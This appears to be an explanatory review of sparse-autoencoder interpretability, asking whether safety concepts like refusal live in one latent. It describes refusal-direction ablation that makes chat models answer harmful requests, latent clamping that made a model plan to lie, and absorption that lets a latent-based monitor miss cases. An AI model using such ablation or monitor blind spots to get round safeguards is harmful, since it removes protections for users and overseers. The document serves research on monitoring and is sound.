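# Sparse autoencoder features for safety concepts and the assumption that a concept lives in one latent dimension

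## What a sparse autoencoder does, and what it means to say a concept is one latent

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to describe what goes on inside a larger one, usually a language model. As a language model reads text, it computes long vectors of numbers. The SAE represents each vector with a small number of active units, called latents, out of many thousands or sometimes millions. Many latents respond to something a person can recognise, such as a particular bridge, a bug in code, or a request for help with a crime. This has made SAEs popular in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

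Safety researchers could use such a list to monitor models and change their behavior. Suppose one latent responds to requests that the model is about to refuse. A developer could watch that latent to catch misuse, turn it up to make the model more cautious, or switch it off to see what the model does without it. Each use assumes that the latent can stand in for the concept of refusal. Whether this one-latent assumption holds depends on how language models store information and on what SAE training rewards.

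### Activations as sums of directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The vector it computes for one token at one layer is called an activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer reads from and adds to a running activation vector called the residual stream. Halfway through the network, the residual stream holds the sum of all earlier layers' outputs, and its individual coordinates seldom mean much on their own.

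Directions in the space of activations are more promising. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature (a property that the model represents and uses) has its own direction, and an activation is the weighted sum of the directions of the features present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two features present with strengths x₁ and x₂, which produce the activation x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the features' directions. A feature can still be a complicated function of the text, because only the last step, from features to activation, is a sum. The best-known illustration comes from older word-embedding models, in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

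*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. It lists counterexamples to the strong version, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) disputes that reading, arguing that such circles can arise when a network compresses ordinary one-dimensional features. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, so Lee and colleagues want researchers to state the hypothesis for a specific model, location in the model, feature and dataset.

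The choice of feature matters because a model's features can differ from the concepts that come naturally to people. The survey describes an experiment on a model trained on the moves of Othello games. Linear classifiers that tried to read off whether a square held a black or a white piece, the distinction natural to people, were only 62–75% accurate. Classifiers for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%.

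### More features than dimensions

A space of n dimensions can hold at most n directions that are all at right angles to each other, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Superposition uses these extra directions to store more features than there are dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, because an active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too. Rare features are seldom active together, so interference does them little harm.

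*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) bounds the number of dimensions needed to store m features when at most k are active at a time. With no restriction on the decoding method, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover them all. If each feature has to be read off with a single weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, about k² log m dimensions are enough, and no scheme does much better. In both cases, for a fixed k, the number of features that can be stored grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

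Their analysis also shows that "the direction of a feature" can mean two things. It can mean the vector aᵢ that feature i adds to the activation, or the vector bᵢ whose dot product with the activation recovers the feature's strength. If feature j has strength sⱼ, the reading for feature i is the sum over all j of sⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ). Other features interfere little with this reading when bᵢ is nearly perpendicular to their a vectors, even if the a vectors are strongly correlated with each other. An SAE also has one set of vectors for reading features and another for writing them.

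### Inside the autoencoder

An SAE tries to undo superposition. Given nothing but activations, it has to find a set of directions and the strength of each. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, set out the general form. The encoder turns an activation x, a vector of n numbers, into a vector z:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each row of the matrix W_enc is a reading vector, and there are M of them, with M much larger than n. The encoder multiplies x by every row, adds a bias to each result, and applies a function f that sets most of the results to zero. What remains in z is a list of M non-negative numbers, one per latent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

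x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

Here dᵢ, a column of W_dec, is the decoder vector of latent i, the direction that the latent adds when it is active. The latents and their decoder vectors together make up the dictionary, and M is its width. The average number of latents active on a token is L0. Whatever the SAE fails to rebuild, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts the weights to minimise, over a large sample of activations, the loss

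L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The squared distance penalises bad reconstructions, S penalises non-sparse z, and λ sets the relative weight of these two penalties, neither of which refers to concepts.

The main variants differ in f and S. ReLU SAEs set negative values to zero and use the sum of the latents (the L1 norm) as the penalty, which also shrinks latents that should be large. TopK SAEs keep the k largest values and need no penalty. JumpReLU SAEs keep values above a learned threshold, set the rest to zero, and penalise the number of active latents directly. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) points out that TopK fixes the number of active latents, while JumpReLU needs a lot of tuning to reach a chosen sparsity.

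*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides TopK SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen language models. Activations in Qwen3-8B have 4,096 numbers, and the dictionary for each layer has about 65,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 are active on a token. Reconstruction is never perfect, even with far more latents, and the part an SAE misses can matter a good deal. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model with 10% of its pretraining compute.

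Vocabulary in this field is loose. Many papers call latents "features", and *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, treats "feature", "activation", "neuron" and "dimension" as interchangeable. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) uses "feature" for what the model operates on and "latent" for what the SAE has learned, a distinction worth keeping. A concept is a property that people name, such as refusal or past tense, and the Othello case shows that it need not match any feature. "Direction" is a purely geometric term that covers every decoder vector. It also covers dense directions, such as the difference between two average activations, which one can compute without an SAE.

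### Probes, steering, clamping and ablation

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a concept from activations or latents. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues find that much of the literature blurs this distinction. Testing whether the model uses the information requires intervening on the activations or latents.

Steering means adding a vector to the activations as the model runs, so that h becomes h + αd for some direction d and strength α. Clamping means holding a latent at a fixed value whatever the input. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, do this by splitting the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and its error, changing one latent in the reconstruction, and adding the error back untouched. Since the decoder is linear, clamping latent i at the value c gives

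x′ = x + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

which is steering along the latent's decoder vector, with a strength that depends on the input.

Ablation can mean setting a latent to zero (c = 0 in the formula) or removing a direction from the activations. Removing a direction r of length 1 gives x − (r · x)r, which removes the whole component of x along r, regardless of which latents contributed to it. Setting a latent to zero subtracts only zᵢdᵢ, so it changes nothing on inputs where the latent is already zero.

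### Detection, control and completeness

The one-latent assumption comes in three strengths:

- **Detection:** the latent fires exactly when the concept is present.
- **Control:** changing the latent changes the behaviour that goes with the concept.
- **Completeness:** nothing else carries the concept, so removing the latent removes the concept.

A toy model shows how two latents can detect harmful requests equally well but affect refusal differently. Suppose the later layers add up a refusal score s, and the model refuses with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). On harmless requests s is −3, so the model refuses about 5% of them. Latents A and B both take the value 1 on every harmful request and 0 on every harmless one. How much each adds to the score depends on its decoder vector.

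| Contribution to the score | Refusals of harmful requests | The same, with A ablated | Refusals of harmless requests, with A clamped at 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A adds 0, B adds 6 | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| A adds 3, B adds 3 | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| A adds 6, B does not exist | 95% | 5% | over 99% |

A is a perfect detector in every row. If A adds nothing to the score, clamping or ablating it has no effect. If A and B both add to the score, clamping A changes how often the model refuses, but with A ablated the model still refuses half of the harmful requests and B still detects all of them. All three claims hold only when A alone adds to the score. Clamping A upwards raises refusals of harmless requests to 95% or more whether A contributes alone or with B, so an experimenter who ran only that test could easily mistake a concept shared between two latents for one that A captures completely.

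Real latents can likewise look interpretable but fail to fire when they should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested one half of detection, whether a latent fires whenever it should. They collected texts on which a latent fires, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated it. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores in an SAE on Google's Gemma 2 2B, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Human judges found 79% of the new texts that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% for the real examples themselves, so the quality of the new texts doesn't explain the failures. Most of these latents therefore passed, but about 6% did badly even though they would look sensible to anyone who inspected only the texts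 that activate them. The test left out rare latents and those that needed long contexts, so it may overstate how sensitive latents are in general.

As for control, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave latents in two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. Both scores use the tokens that the latent's decoder vector promotes. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest triggers that are among those tokens, and the output score measures how much amplifying the latent makes the model produce them. Few latents scored high on both. One that fired on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero, and at high strength it only made the model repeat "school". Another had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and it steered the model into fluent sentences about hair. When a latent's input score is low,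 the texts that activate it are a poor guide to what amplifying it will do, though it may still detect something, since its triggers may simply differ from the words it promotes. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports anecdotally that some latents that strongly moved a probe for a grammatical concept had no similar effect on the generated text.

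### The report that popularised safety latents

The habit of treating a labelled latent as the concept itself comes in large part from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in May 2024. Anthropic had earlier found interpretable latents in a one-layer model. For that paper, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

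Clamping a Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest observed value made the model begin to describe itself as the bridge. In demonstrations that bore directly on safety, clamping a latent for unsafe code made the model write a buffer overflow, and clamping one for secrecy made it plan, in its scratchpad, to lie to the user. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty corrected an answer in which the model had falsely claimed to have forgotten a word. The researchers also compared seven latents with dense directions built from one or two examples each. In five of the seven cases, only the latent steered the model usefully, although they expected dense directions to do better with more data.

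For the latents they studied, Templeton and colleagues set out to establish half of detection (the concept is reliably present when the latent is active) and control (intervening on the latent has the expected effect). They left the other half of detection, how reliably a latent responds to its concept, to future work because they had no rigorous way to measure it. They did not claim completeness either. They suspected that their "code error" latent was one of many for different kinds of error. The model could list every London borough, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a latent in the largest SAE. They noted that the reconstructions could still represent the missing boroughs as combinations of broader latents, much as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City.

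The team also wrote in the report's appendix that they usually had to clamp latents far outside their normal range to get interesting behaviour. They suspected this was because they moved one latent at a time, when several related ones would ordinarily be active together. They wrote that the work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", and warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

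Other researchers still built the assumption that a concept is one latent into their methods. Gao and colleagues scored SAEs on 61 classification tasks by finding, for each task, the single latent that best predicted the answer. They acknowledged that the score "leans on strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural". More recently, the Qwen Team took a similar approach in *Qwen-Scope*. They rank latents by activation on a faulty answer, find one for Chinese text, and suppress it to stop the model from switching to Chinese in the middle of an English reply. This is good evidence that suppressing the latent controls the behavior in the case shown, but it doesn't show how many other latents carry the same concept.

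### One direction can be many latents

Evidence that a concept has one direction does not show that it has one latent. Suppose a concept corresponds to the direction (0.6, 0.8) in a two-dimensional space, and the dictionary contains the decoder vectors d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1). The concept is then 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂, which is one direction but takes two latents to represent. If the dictionary also had a latent with decoder vector (0.6, 0.8), that latent alone could represent the concept, with no change to the language model.

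In a full-sized SAE, the decoder vectors greatly outnumber the dimensions, so as long as they span the space, every direction can be written as a combination of them in infinitely many ways. Some of these combinations require negative coefficients, which an encoder with non-negative outputs can't produce. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a technique that breaks a steering vector into latents and drops those that seem unrelated to the target concept. The survey also warns that the dictionary may have no latent for honesty. The refusal direction, a dense direction that separates the requests a model refuses from those it answers, is therefore little evidence by itself of how many latents refusal occupies.

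Conversely, a latent with a clean label does not show that the concept behind it is one-dimensional. If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, a latent that fires only on Tuesdays may cover one short arc of that circle.

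## How training divides one concept among several latents

An SAE can represent the same direction with many different sums of decoder vectors, and training selects the sum that gives the lowest loss. A dictionary that splits a concept into pieces therefore has a lower loss than one that keeps it whole whenever the pieces reconstruct activations more accurately or with fewer latents active at a time. This can happen because of how concepts relate to each other, the shape a concept has inside the model, or the SAE's settings.

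### Feature splitting

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses punctuation marks as an example. Suppose a model represents every comma as p + c₁, every full stop as p + c₂ and every question mark as p + c₃, where p stands for punctuation in general and all four vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A narrow SAE may have only one latent for punctuation. If the marks are equally common, its best decoder vector points along p plus the average of the three c's, which leaves a squared error of 2/3 on each token. A wider SAE can have three latents, one along each p + cᵢ, which reduces the error to zero with still only one active latent per token.

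Separate latents for p, c₁, c₂ and c₃ would also rebuild everything perfectly, but two of them would have to be active on each token. So the wider SAE ends up with a latent for each mark and none for punctuation, although p is still present as a component of all three decoder vectors. This is feature splitting, the replacement of one broad latent in a small SAE by several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Similar arithmetic applies to independent features that often occur together. An SAE can save a latent by learning "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle", which spreads "red" over as many latents as there are common red shapes. (A second SAE, trained on the first one's decoder vectors, can partly take such combinations apart.)

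Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a split in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. An SAE with about 16,000 latents on the first layer of Gemma 2 2B has one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". To count such splits, Chanin and colleagues trained probes on the best latent for each letter, then on the best two, and so on. They looked for jumps in F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if a classifier finds most true cases and has few false positives. For L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and each further latent by less than 0.01. For N, even the second latent added less than 0.01, so N had not split. Splits were more common in SAEs with a lower L0.

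Chanin and colleagues don't consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, since both latents are easy to find and the finer distinction is sometimes useful. That seems right for letters, which are always either upper or lower case. Their argument is less reassuring for a concept such as "harmful request", because nobody has a complete list of the kinds of harmful request, so nobody knows how many latents to look for. Anthropic suspected that its "code error" latent was one of many, which fits the same pattern.

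### Feature absorption

Splitting removes the general latent. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but does not fire on cases where a more specific latent fires instead.

Let p be a unit vector for a general feature, such as "starts with S", and let c be a unit vector at right angles to it for a specific feature, such as the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, c never appears without p. The SAE receives p on other S-words (leaving aside whatever else those words contain) and p + c on "short". Two different dictionaries rebuild both inputs perfectly:

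| | Latents along p and c | Latents along p and (p + c)/√2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input p | general 1, specific 0 | general 1, specific 0 |
| Input p + c | general 1, specific 1 | general 0, specific 1.41 |
| L0 on p + c | 2 | 1 |
| Total activation on p + c | 2 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary has the lower sparsity penalty, whether the penalty counts active latents or adds up their values. The encoder can easily produce the values this dictionary needs. If the general latent's reading vector is p − c, its value is 1 on p and 1 − 1 = 0 on p + c. If the specific latent's reading vector is √2c, its value is 0 on p and 1.41 on p + c.

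With p present on 25% of inputs and c on 5%, the average number of active latents falls only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.25. But because the two dictionaries reconstruct the inputs equally well, this small difference is enough for training to favor the sparser one.

Chanin and colleagues ran this experiment with the same frequencies. They generated activations from four features in a 50-dimensional space and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When c could occur only with p, the latent for p did not activate whenever c was present, and the decoder vector of the latent for c contained p as well as c. The SAE still recovered the other two features correctly.

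They also proved that absorption can happen gradually. Let δ be the share of p that has moved into the specific latent, from 0 to 1. In their proof, the decoder vector can grow longer than 1, and the total activation on p + c is 2 − δ. If decoder vectors must have length 1, as in the table, the total is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. Either way, each small step towards absorption lowers the loss, so gradient descent can move from the correct dictionary to the absorbed one. TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but silencing the general latent frees one of their k places for another latent. A TopK variant showed the same absorption in a similar toy model.

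Few real concepts are nested as strictly as words and their first letters. When c occurred without p 5% of the time, the general latent no longer switched off on p + c, but its value dropped from 1 to 0.67. This partial absorption may be more relevant to safety, since most dangerous topics also come up in harmless requests. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.8 would still miss every case of p + c.

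### The first-letter experiment

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues used a task with easily checked answers. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations at the word in question. For each letter, they picked the latent whose reading vector was closest to the probe. The latents varied a lot in quality, and they did not match the probes in any SAE.

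In one SAE on layer 3, the best latent for words starting with S had an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most of these words, and "starts with S" would have seemed an obvious name for it. It did not fire on "short", even though the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Instead, a latent for variants of the word "short" fired. Ablating that latent sharply reduced the model's preference for S over other letters. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent's decoder vector, ablating the latent had no significant effect. The "short" latent was therefore supplying the information that the word starts with S.

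This latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But on "short" this latent was about five times as active as the main one, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Someone who searched the dictionary for latents that point along the probe would find the main latent and could easily dismiss this one.

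Chanin and colleagues then measured an absorption rate among the tokens that the probe classifies correctly. They counted a token as a case of absorption if none of the known latents for the letter activated and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and a few they trained themselves on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Rates rose with width and with sparsity. The true rates are probably higher, because this definition leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together. It also can't detect absorption after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, since by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it gives its answer.

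Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, applied a later version of the test to SAEs on four models. On a scale where 0 means no absorption, their TopK SAEs scored 0.24 and 0.32 on two layers of Gemma 2 2B, 0.23 on Qwen3-4B, and 0.50 and 0.53 on the much smaller Pythia-70M. The Gemma SAEs had 230 active latents per token, far more than usual. Going by the trend Chanin and colleagues found, this should have kept absorption down.

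Bussmann and colleagues show how such a gap appears as an SAE gets wider. They trained SAEs with between 30 and 10,000 latents on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and girls' names, including Lily and Sue. In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on Lily, which had its own latent.

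Absorption also makes control of the model's output uneven. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter that Gemma 2 2B reported by zeroing the latent for the true letter and activating the latent for another. The edit worked completely on some tokens and not at all on others, a difference that an average effect would hide. It worked better with SAEs of about 16,000 latents than with SAEs of about 65,000.

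### Two-sided concepts

In the usual types of SAE, a latent's value can't be negative, so the SAE may need two latents for a concept if the model places its opposite values on opposite sides of zero. Suppose references to the future add a vector t to the activation, references to the past add −t, and text unrelated to time adds neither. A latent with decoder vector t can supply t but not −t, so the SAE needs a second latent whose decoder vector points the other way.

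A single latent could represent both the past and the future if the decoder bias contained −t. A latent with decoder vector t could then take the value 0 for the past, 1 for neutral text and 2 for the future. But it would have to be active on all neutral text, and most tokens probably have little to do with time, so two latents that are both inactive on neutral text would give a sparser code. Zhu and colleagues note that an SAE can also lose one side of the axis entirely.

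When the concept is split between two latents, switching off the "future" latent moves an activation only to neutral. To move it from future to past, an experimenter also has to switch on the "past" latent, which requires knowing that the two latents represent opposite ends of the same concept.

Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy, AbsTopK, which keeps the k latents with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative. In their main example, one latent is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. Their other example of a two-sided concept is sentiment, and they did not examine past and future.

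On a benchmark of harmful requests, Zhu and colleagues found that AbsTopK steered models slightly better than TopK. They tested two layers each of Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 2B. AbsTopK beat TopK by 0.4 to 3.1 points in all four cases, while both methods improved on the unsteered model by at least 50 points. AbsTopK does little to reduce absorption. Its absorption score was lower than TopK's in six of eight model layers, the same in one and higher in one, and the largest difference was 0.07.

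Studies disagree on whether AbsTopK reconstructs activations more accurately than TopK. Zhu and colleagues found that it did at most sparsity levels. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found the same on synthetic data, but TopK was more accurate on activations from a language model and a vision model, possibly because of differences in training. The paper also points out that allowing negative values effectively doubles a dictionary's capacity, so some of AbsTopK's gains may have little to do with two-sided concepts.

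Opposite directions can also represent unrelated concepts. In the toy network described earlier, which stored four rare features in two dimensions, unrelated features formed opposite pairs. A standard SAE would correctly give each feature its own latent, whereas AbsTopK could easily merge the two features in a pair.

### Curved concepts

Some concepts take many values that lie along a curve. For example, a concept might have eight values spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, are enough to represent all of them. The four values on these axes need one active latent each and the four in between need two, so the number of active latents (L0) averages 1.5 and the total activation averages 1.21. Using eight latents, one for each value, reduces both averages to 1. An SAE with enough latents therefore achieves better sparsity with eight narrow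 latents than with four that together span the concept's plane.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which latents can cover such a curve or surface, which they call a manifold:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents rebuilds every point, as with the four latents above.
- **Shattering:** different latents cover different parts, with almost no overlap, as with the eight.
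- **Dilution:** many partly redundant latents overlap, and no small group of them accounts for the whole.

In a synthetic test with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, TopK SAEs came closest to capturing the shapes with about four active latents. The shapes shattered when fewer latents were active and became diluted when more were.

The team trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They first checked that the model uses these curves. For example, moving an activation along the temperature curve smoothly changed which words the model predicted to describe the weather. They then measured how much of each manifold the SAEs could rebuild with a limited number of latents. Accuracy kept improving as they allowed more latents, well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, so they concluded that current SAEs are mostly in the diluted state.

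The clearest case is years, which the model arranges along a helix. Most of the SAEs learned some latents for the last digit of the year and others for the decade. The year 1987, for example, might activate one latent for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s. Neither latent would be a good proxy for the concept of a year or of time.

Bhalla and colleagues regard this division as a mismatch between SAEs and the geometry of models. Their case is strong for years and temperatures, which vary continuously and whose intermediate points have sensible effects. It is weaker for concepts with a few separate values, such as the days of the week. Some researchers argue that the circle of days is only a by-product of compression. If so, one latent per day could be the correct description.

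### Too few or too many active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, which is the number of features active on an average token. It shows that an SAE with a lower L0 mixes together features whose occurrences are correlated. Researchers usually treat the choice of L0 as a trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, in which any low value is acceptable.

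A simplified example shows why a latent's decoder vector mixes several features. Suppose feature A is present on 40% of all tokens, but on 60% of the tokens that contain feature B. Suppose also that sparsity lets the SAE activate B's latent but not A's on B's tokens, and that the decoder bias already supplies the average amount of A, which is 0.4. Adding another 0.2 of A's direction to B's decoder vector then reduces the expected squared error on those tokens from 0.28 to 0.24. If A were present on only 20% of B's tokens, the best addition would be −0.2. Each latent therefore picks up a little of the features that are more common than average on its tokens, and a negative amount of those that are less common.

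Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed both effects in a toy model with five features, of which an average of two were active at a time. One feature, A, was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features correctly. When they started an SAE with an L0 of 1.8 at the correct solution, training moved it away until the latents for the other four features each contained a piece of A. When they made the correlations negative, those latents contained negative pieces of A instead.

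In a larger toy model, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 5 reached a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary restricted to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Ranking SAEs by reconstruction at a given L0, the standard way to compare them, would therefore have favored the incorrect dictionary. Every latent mixed features at an L0 of 5. An L0 of 18 also led to mixing, but many latents stayed correct. Raising L0 from 2 to 11 during training left many latents wrong, whereas lowering it from 20 to 11 led the SAE to learn the correct features.

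Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking for the L0 at which decoder vectors are least similar on average, because sharing components makes them more similar. In toy models, this method finds the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B, its result matches the L0 at which small sets of latents work best as probes. By this standard, most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

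If that is right, pieces of a concept such as refusal could be in the decoder vectors of many latents with unrelated labels. Ablating the refusal latent would leave those pieces in place, and amplifying one of the other latents would add a little refusal. However, a single correct L0 may not suit every concept equally well. In the first-letter experiment, the best latents for rare letters such as Z occurred at the lowest L0, while those for other letters occurred at an L0 of around 30 to 50.

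### How many latents a human label takes

These mechanisms explain why a concept might need several latents, but not how often it does. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) counted the latents for 312 attributes that people had labelled in photographs of birds, such as a cone-shaped bill or a striped breast. They trained SAEs on representations of these photographs from CLIP, a model of images and captions, so their counts are for images rather than text.

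For each attribute, Klotz and colleagues picked the latent that best matched the labels. They then kept adding the latent that best matched the photographs not yet covered, until doing so no longer improved F1. A group counted as active if any of its latents was active. In one TopK SAE, half of the attributes took no more than five latents, and very few took more than ten. So for at least half of the attributes, adding latents to the first one improved F1.

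This count probably overstates how much concepts are split. A latent was added for any improvement in F1, and across the SAEs the scores levelled off after about three latents. Some labels are also narrower than what the SAE learned. The group matched to "orange upperparts" responded to orange birds in general, including some that were orange only underneath. But the method can also miss concepts that depend on latents firing together. If one latent responds to stripes and another to bellies, a group that is active when either fires is a poor detector of striped bellies.

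Groups of up to three latents matched the labels better than single latents in all four types of SAE, on both the bird photographs and a second collection of everyday scenes. In JumpReLU SAEs on the bird photographs, the groups' match mostly improved as the dictionary grew to 4,096 latents, while the single latents' match slowly got worse. One would expect this if wider dictionaries split concepts. Even the groups did much worse than linear probes trained directly on CLIP's representations, so the SAEs had turned only part of the available information into recognisable latents.

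Klotz and colleagues also edited photographs to change one attribute at a time, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off as they should. For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, the score on this test peaked at a small dictionary width and then fell sharply, even as the latents' match with the labels kept improving. In a wide dictionary, some latents that seem to belong to a concept may therefore only be correlated with it.

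### Matryoshka SAEs

The main proposed remedy for splitting and absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls. It puts the latents in a fixed order and requires the first few to rebuild the activation on their own, then a larger set that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. The reconstruction part of the loss becomes a sum:

L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

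Here x̂₁ uses only the smallest set of latents and x̂ₙ uses all of them. The smallest set is too small to have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, so a single latent for punctuation in general works best there.

The same loss discourages absorption. In the worked example, suppose the general latent is in the smallest set and the specific one is not. On p + c, the squared error in the first term is 1 if the general latent fires and contributes p, and 2 if it does not fire. Absorption still means one fewer active latent, but it now makes the reconstruction worse. This works only if some set contains the general latent without the specific one. Bussmann and colleagues tested one version with fixed sets and another that draws the set sizes at random during training, so a boundary can fall almost anywhere in the order of latents.

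In a toy model with nested features, a standard SAE absorbed the general features and a Matryoshka SAE recovered them. On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active latents per token, Matryoshka SAEs had much lower absorption rates than standard ones, and their decoder vectors overlapped less. They were also better for probing with a few latents and for erasing a chosen concept. As the dictionary grew, Matryoshka SAEs often held steady or improved on such tasks, while other types of SAE tended to get worse.

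Matryoshka SAEs take somewhat longer to train and reconstruct activations slightly less accurately. In Bhalla and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.1 8B, the Matryoshka version explained 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points less of the variance than an otherwise similar SAE in three of four comparisons, and 0.5 points more in the fourth.

Nested training does not let latents take negative values, and it has not solved the problem of curved concepts either. Matryoshka SAEs were among the five types that Bhalla and colleagues tested, and they too spread years and days over many latents. The results for images are also mixed. On the edited everyday scenes, the latents that Klotz and colleagues matched to objects responded less reliably in Matryoshka SAEs than in the other types. The first latents in the order have to be general, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025)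 points out that they are not guaranteed to be the same in another training run or at another L0.

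## Refusal as a direction in activation space

The number of sparse autoencoder latents needed to represent refusal depends partly on how the language model represents it. The simplest possibility is that the model represents refusal as a single direction in activation space, and the evidence that made this view popular is strong.

### One direction in 13 models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model they computed a difference in means:

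r = (1/|H|) Σ x(t) − (1/|B|) Σ x(t)

The first sum runs over a set H of 128 harmful instructions and the second over a set B of 128 harmless ones. x(t) is the activation for instruction t at a fixed layer and token position. The positions were the template tokens between the user's request and the model's reply. Each combination of layer and position gives its own r, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that controlled refusal best on separate instructions while changing other behaviour least.

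Adding the refusal direction r to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga can be "dangerous and potentially harmful". With the component along r removed, models that normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) extends the result to Falcon-Mamba-7B, which is a state-space model rather than a transformer. A single rotation maps the refusal direction from a transformer's activation space into Falcon-Mamba's, where it still controls refusal.

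Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and left open whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as harm or danger. They could not tell these apart from their data, because the models refused nearly all harmful instructions and answered nearly all harmless ones. Their method also could not have found a second direction at the same layer and position, because subtracting one average from another gives only one vector.

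### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to search for refusal directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They required that adding more of a direction make refusal steadily more likely, and that removing it make the model answer harmful requests without affecting its replies to harmless ones.

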